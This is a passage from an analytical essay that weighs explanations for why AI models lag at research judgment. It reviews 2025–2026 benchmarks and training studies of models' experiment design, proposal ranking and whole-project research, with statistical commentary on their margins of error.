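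Even if Carlsmith's plan works, conceptual alignment research would come after the empirical work that supports it. Automated capabilities research could produce more powerful systems while people were still doing the conceptual work slowly themselves. Companies have good commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate work that is hard to check, but Carlsmith worries that they might learn too late. A company that loses money on a failed training run can try again, but it may not get a second chance after a mistaken safety assessment.

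How serious this delay would be depends on how much conceptual research people need, and when they need it. Carlsmith assumes that making a superintelligent system safe will take a lot of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best humans without first making major conceptual advances. If he is right, people could build that system mainly through empirical work and then have machines help with the remaining research.

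### The predictions compared

| Explanation | Early or late | Which part of research first | What would speed it up | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | Early, before plumbing and surgery | Abstract reasoning | More computing, plus paid or machine-made examples | Robots match plumbers while research judgment lags despite ample records |
| Dependence objection | Late, after common sense | Closed problems with fixed rules | Better common-sense knowledge | A system without common sense chooses projects as well as experts |
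| Data | Late, but the lag shrinks as records grow | Judging finished papers, and fields that record their decisions | Logs of decisions, including abandoned projects | Many more suitable records bring no improvement, or a system reaches expert level without them |
| Feedback | Early where a metric scores the work, late where people can only argue | Small choices with results within hours | Faster experiments, simulators and more accurate graders | Judgment on conceptual questions reaches expert level before judgment on metric-driven ones |

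### Where the explanations agree

Some of these predictions overlap, so they could come true without showing which explanation is right. If machines automate research before plumbing, that will fit the evolutionary explanation. It will also fit the data explanation, because researchers write down much more than plumbers do. The feedback explanation could account for it too, because an experiment on a computer is much easier to repeat than a repair under a sink. Erdil's main forecast could therefore turn out right even if the evolutionary explanation is wrong.

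The data and feedback explanations make the same predictions most often. Both predict that machines will learn to write good code before they learn to choose good projects, because code has plenty of public examples and automatic tests. Both also predict that machines will judge finished papers better than future projects, since papers come with more text and quicker verdicts, and that machines will master conceptual alignment research late, because the field is young and its claims are hard to check. The dependence objection is also consistent with that last prediction.

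Logs of research done with AI agents have the same ambiguity as robot simulators, since they often contain both decisions and results. If training on them improves a model's judgment, the improvement could come from the examples of good decisions or from the results. To find out which, a developer could train one model on the decisions and reasons with all results removed, and another only on the scored results of its own experiments. The developer could then test both on finished human projects that neither has seen, having them continue each project from partway through. Bowkis and colleagues suggest this kind of test, in which agents receive a project's documents, meeting notes and code up to some point and continue from there, while people do the same for comparison.

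Established areas of philosophy could also distinguish between the two explanations. Philosophers publish much of their reasoning, including objections and replies, but they have no experiments to settle their main disagreements. If scarce data is what delays a skill, models should master philosophical judgment early, but if weak feedback is the cause, they should master it late. Carlsmith's good impression of models' philosophy slightly favours the data explanation. However, philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers, so models may have had useful feedback from people.

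A new experimental field with automatic scoring would reverse the conditions, because it would have almost no records but would let an agent test thousands of ideas a day. If agents quickly learned which experiments to run there, that would support the feedback explanation, unless they had brought the skill from an older field.

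## What tests of AI research judgment have found

Nobody has tried that in a new field yet, but since late 2025 several groups have tested models' research judgment directly. They tested decisions ranging from the next step in a debugging session to the conduct of a whole project. Feedback is slower for the larger decisions, so if the feedback explanation is right, models should do worse on them.

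### The next step in a session

Anthropic tested the smallest decisions, those about what to do next in an investigation. Between January and March 2026, its researchers had used Claude for open-ended investigations, such as working out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments in these sessions when the researcher went in a direction that led nowhere useful before the session recovered. Each model read only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

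Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so Mythos Preview's 64% win rate doesn't show that it had better judgment than they did. If we looked only at one good researcher's mistakes, an equally good colleague would usually seem better. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choice only as a baseline for comparing models. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, where the models won only about 20% of the time.

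A model that took over from the researcher would face both kinds of moment. Suppose a fraction f of all moments are detours, and Mythos Preview wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest. Its overall win rate is then

0.64f + 0.20(1 − f) = 0.20 + 0.44f.

This is above 50% only if f is more than 68% (0.30/0.44). Anthropic doesn't say how common detours are, but a researcher who took a detour at two out of three decisions would rarely finish a project. The 68% threshold is rough, since the margin of error on the 64% alone could put the threshold anywhere from 57% to 84%. Many ordinary moments also belong to neither group.

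The judge is another weakness. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge could only estimate what they would have led to. It also had information about what eventually worked, and may have given a high score to a suggestion that resembled it only by luck.

This result does little to show which explanation is right. The feedback explanation predicts early progress on small choices like these, but Erdil also expects machines to learn research early, and a company with so many session logs could have trained its models on them.

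### Designing experiments for a fixed score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) avoided the problem of imagined results by running the experiments that models proposed. It has eight AI research problems on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested only describes experiments and reads the reports, so good programming can't hide poor choices. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

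At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the baseline for measuring how much computing a model saves. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be true because, near the end of a project, even a slightly better score may take many more hours to reach.

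The models did this without introducing any component that was new to the literature, according to another model, which sorted 540 of their final submissions by how much they drew on published work. The experts introduced none either. Of their submissions, 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined published components and 8% modified a published component. These problems seem to reward choosing well among known methods, so they can't show whether people are better than models at inventing new ones.

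People were better at deciding which results to trust. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people with the strongest runs first measured how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for luck and rarely abandoned an idea partway through. Yet its estimated multiplier was about 1.7. These weaknesses may matter less when a fast and accurate score soon reveals a bad choice.

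Models also have limited ability to predict what an experiment will show. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main runs. The best forecasts were about halfway in accuracy between repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will not close 90% of that gap until about 2030.

For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the data used to check progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The feedback explanation predicts such falls, but with only four problems, neither was statistically significant. The experts did not attempt these versions, so we don't know whether they would have lost as much.

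These results fit the feedback explanation well. Models have passed a strong human baseline at choosing experiments where a metric quickly scores the work, as Chen and colleagues' agents did on alignment benchmarks. But Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test the choice of research problems. To apply their trend to forecasts of AI progress, they have to assume that skill at choosing problems improves at the same rate, which the feedback explanation gives a reason to doubt.

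### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests how well models judge proposals for empirical AI safety research. It compares their judgments with experts' preferences, because a proposal has no results to score until somebody does the research.

Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored one at least two points higher. The model being tested has to pick the proposal that researcher scored higher.

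Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with the researcher 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher 60% of the time, and the other 18 models scored close to chance.

Even the 60% could be luck. The standard error for a model that guesses on 92 pairs is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052,

so 95% of such models would score between about 40% and 60%. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best of them would reach 60% roughly two times in five. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the 92 pairs reuse 50 proposals, some of them up to ten times. On the other hand, Fable 5 scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length, which suggests some real skill. The 17-point gap to the experts has a margin of error of at least 13 points, so it is probably real but could be small.

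Before discussion, the experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgments after discussion, but that figure is based on only 65 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 11 points.

To see what this noise does to the benchmark, suppose every pair has one better proposal and each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

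a² + (1 − a)².

An agreement rate of 53% gives a = 62%. The final benchmark's agreement rate of 77% gives a = 87%, so even a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels. By the same reasoning, a model that scores 60% on that benchmark picks the better proposal about 64% of the time.

But there may not be one better proposal. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of disagreements to somebody misreading a proposal, which discussion can fix. Another 21% arose because researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, found the same thing among quantum researchers, who had opposite preferences about the same pairs of proposals. Some apparent label noise is therefore a real difference in taste.

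Models also made mistakes that had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on a sample of only 18 pairs, or about three more correct answers.

Baig and colleagues' results, compared with Jaffe and Sherburn's, support the feedback explanation. The multiplier on four problems with a clear score rose eightfold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0, while both models stayed near chance at choosing between proposals. The data explanation can also account for this, since expert verdicts on safety proposals are rare. A benchmark of 92 pairs could also easily miss a modest improvement.

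The experts' judgements are what Silver and Sutton call prejudgements, because nobody has carried out the 50 proposals. A model that recognised a good idea the experts had missed would therefore lose points. TastyBench, an earlier benchmark from December 2025, instead used the research community's later response. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations. Models read a short description of each paper's main idea and compared the papers in pairs.

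Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly. The benchmark had no human comparison, so experts might have done just as badly from such short descriptions. With 38 papers, two unrelated rankings can easily have a correlation of 0.3 in either direction by chance. Citation speed also depends on fashion and on who wrote the paper, as well as on the idea. Weak judgment could explain the poor predictions, but the result gives little evidence for it over these other explanations.

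### Whole projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested judgment over a whole project. They took the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differs from what a model was built for. For each question, they gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and rented chips for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

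They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, which included running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing set-ups. Their first hypotheses also resembled the authors' early ideas, so the agents didn't fail for lack of a reasonable starting point.

The agents failed mainly at deciding what to conclude and what to do next. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and quickly discarded any hypothesis that failed. If a small test detects a good idea only 40% of the time, an agent that drops ideas after one failed test will discard 60% of its good ones. Since the agents began with their most ambitious hypotheses, this habit left them with the weakest.

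The two agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing system never recommended acceptance over 15 rounds of revision. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline.

This complicates the feedback explanation a little, because the agents got a verdict quickly and didn't use it well. But the explanation is mainly about feedback during training, and the agents may never have had training that rewarded them for abandoning a failing project. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide such a reward. They can't tell whether their own reviewer was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

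The data explanation also fits, since published papers rarely show researchers abandoning one approach for another. The dependence objection fits too. Kirgis and colleagues connect the agents' failure to rethink their approach with the familiar fact that language models often don't question the premise of a request. The agents also seemed to have little sense of how much they could do in a day. Both problems look more like failures of common sense than of abstract reasoning.

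Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers. The agents had no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing. The research team, which includes Arvind Narayanan, discloses that some of its core members doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Those doubts could have influenced how the team designed and interpreted the test, though it released the reviews so that others could check them.

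To see whether the agent software was to blame, the team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. This agent found better data, but its experiments were also too small and it also made no original contribution. It spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. Jaffe and Sherburn measured a multiplier of 0.84 for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 5.5, so newer models may already do better. Nobody has published a repeat of the case studies with Opus 5.5.

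### Supplying the missing examples

Researchers can test the data explanation directly by giving models more suitable examples, most quickly by putting them in the prompt. Baig and colleagues gave models some of the researchers' preferences along with the scoring guide, then tested the models on other proposals. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54%, up from 48% with the guide alone, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%.

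Both changes are within the range of chance. The models' explanations are more informative, since many relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Baig and colleagues concluded that the examples weren't teaching the models to judge better in general. This is only weak evidence against the data explanation, because examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters and are far fewer than it would see in training.

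Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on a much larger scale, using 720,341 pairs of papers they had built. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. Each model read the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasoned about them and chose one paper. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the one with more citations.

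A model with 30 billion parameters improved from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 new pairs. On papers published in 2025, after the training period, it improved from 71.7% to 83.1%. The two versions differed mainly in the added training, as in the best robot experiments, so the gains are good evidence that the examples helped.

Some of the improvement may come from more consistent answers, however. A model got credit only if it chose the right paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25%. The smallest model scored only 5.3% before training, probably because it often favoured a paper for its position. It scored 61.9% afterwards, and part of that gain must come from breaking this habit. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without the training, which is statistically indistinguishable from a larger trained model's 82.7%.

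The larger doubt is whether the model learned to recognise important research or only to predict popularity. Its task is to pick the paper with more citations. In a published sample of its reasoning, the trained model uses publication dates and "citation momentum", and picks a paper on an optimisation algorithm partly because such algorithms stay in use longer than methods for preparing data. This is a sensible way to predict popularity, which is related to importance, but a researcher who chose projects this way would mostly join crowded fields. The abstracts also describe finished work, while a researcher choosing a project doesn't know the results.

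Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) partly avoided this problem in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They reduced published papers to short pitches containing only the research question and the theory behind it, then trained models to predict which of four journal tiers had published each paper. In management research, the training set had 4,479 pitches and the test set had 120.

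| Judge of the 120 management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 leading models | 31.1% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on past decisions | 59.2% |

The best of the trained models had only 4 billion parameters, but it outperformed much larger models because it had seen the relevant examples. This strongly supports the data explanation on this task. The model also beat the experts by more than sampling error would explain. But each pitch had only about three expert ratings on average, and nobody had first trained the experts on thousands of labelled cases.

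Gong and colleagues object to using citations as a training signal because citations build up over years and depend on the prestige of authors and journals. Their own signal, a journal's tier, is closer to an editor's decision, but they call it a proxy too. It reflects editors' tastes and what was fashionable, and it leaves out papers that no journal accepted.

Fan and colleagues questioned whether a model should learn a single standard. Their system first learns a general ranking from what happened to past research, then adapts it to one person using 15 comparisons between proposals. It recovered opposite preferences that changing the weight of each criterion would have missed. This shows that a model with a general starting point can learn a person's taste from little data, but not that the person's taste is good.

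All three training methods therefore taught models to predict a human response to research. To show that a model had learned judgment, researchers would have to let it choose among new projects, carry out the projects it chose and those it rejected, and compare the results. The system described earlier that learned from pairs of past ideas comes closer, because its labels were experimental results. Its accuracy of 63.6% can't be compared directly with the 83% on citations, but predicting what works may be much harder than predicting what people will cite.

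### Anthropic's two readings

Anthropic considers two interpretations of the progress so far. In the first, research taste is one more skill that models fail at for a time and then acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny, working out what other people think and solving linguistic riddles. In the second, more computing and data may not produce the judgment that distinguishes a great researcher from a competent one. Progress would then need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind current language models.

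Anthropic thinks such a stall is unlikely, because every capability it can measure has kept improving. The rapid rise in the *TasteVal* multiplier, published four months later, supports the first reading for experimental design. But nobody has yet measured whether models are getting better at choosing research problems that turn out well. The comparison with jokes is also imperfect, because people have written a great deal about why jokes are funny but very little about why they abandoned a project.

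Data could still help under the second reading. Gong and colleagues found that a few thousand examples helped more than a much larger model did, so collecting the right records could still end a stall under ordinary scaling. Anthropic argues that AI research would speed up even if Claude never acquired good taste, because most progress is incremental and each researcher could direct far more work. In that case, people would still choose the problems, and their judgment would affect many more experiments than it does now.
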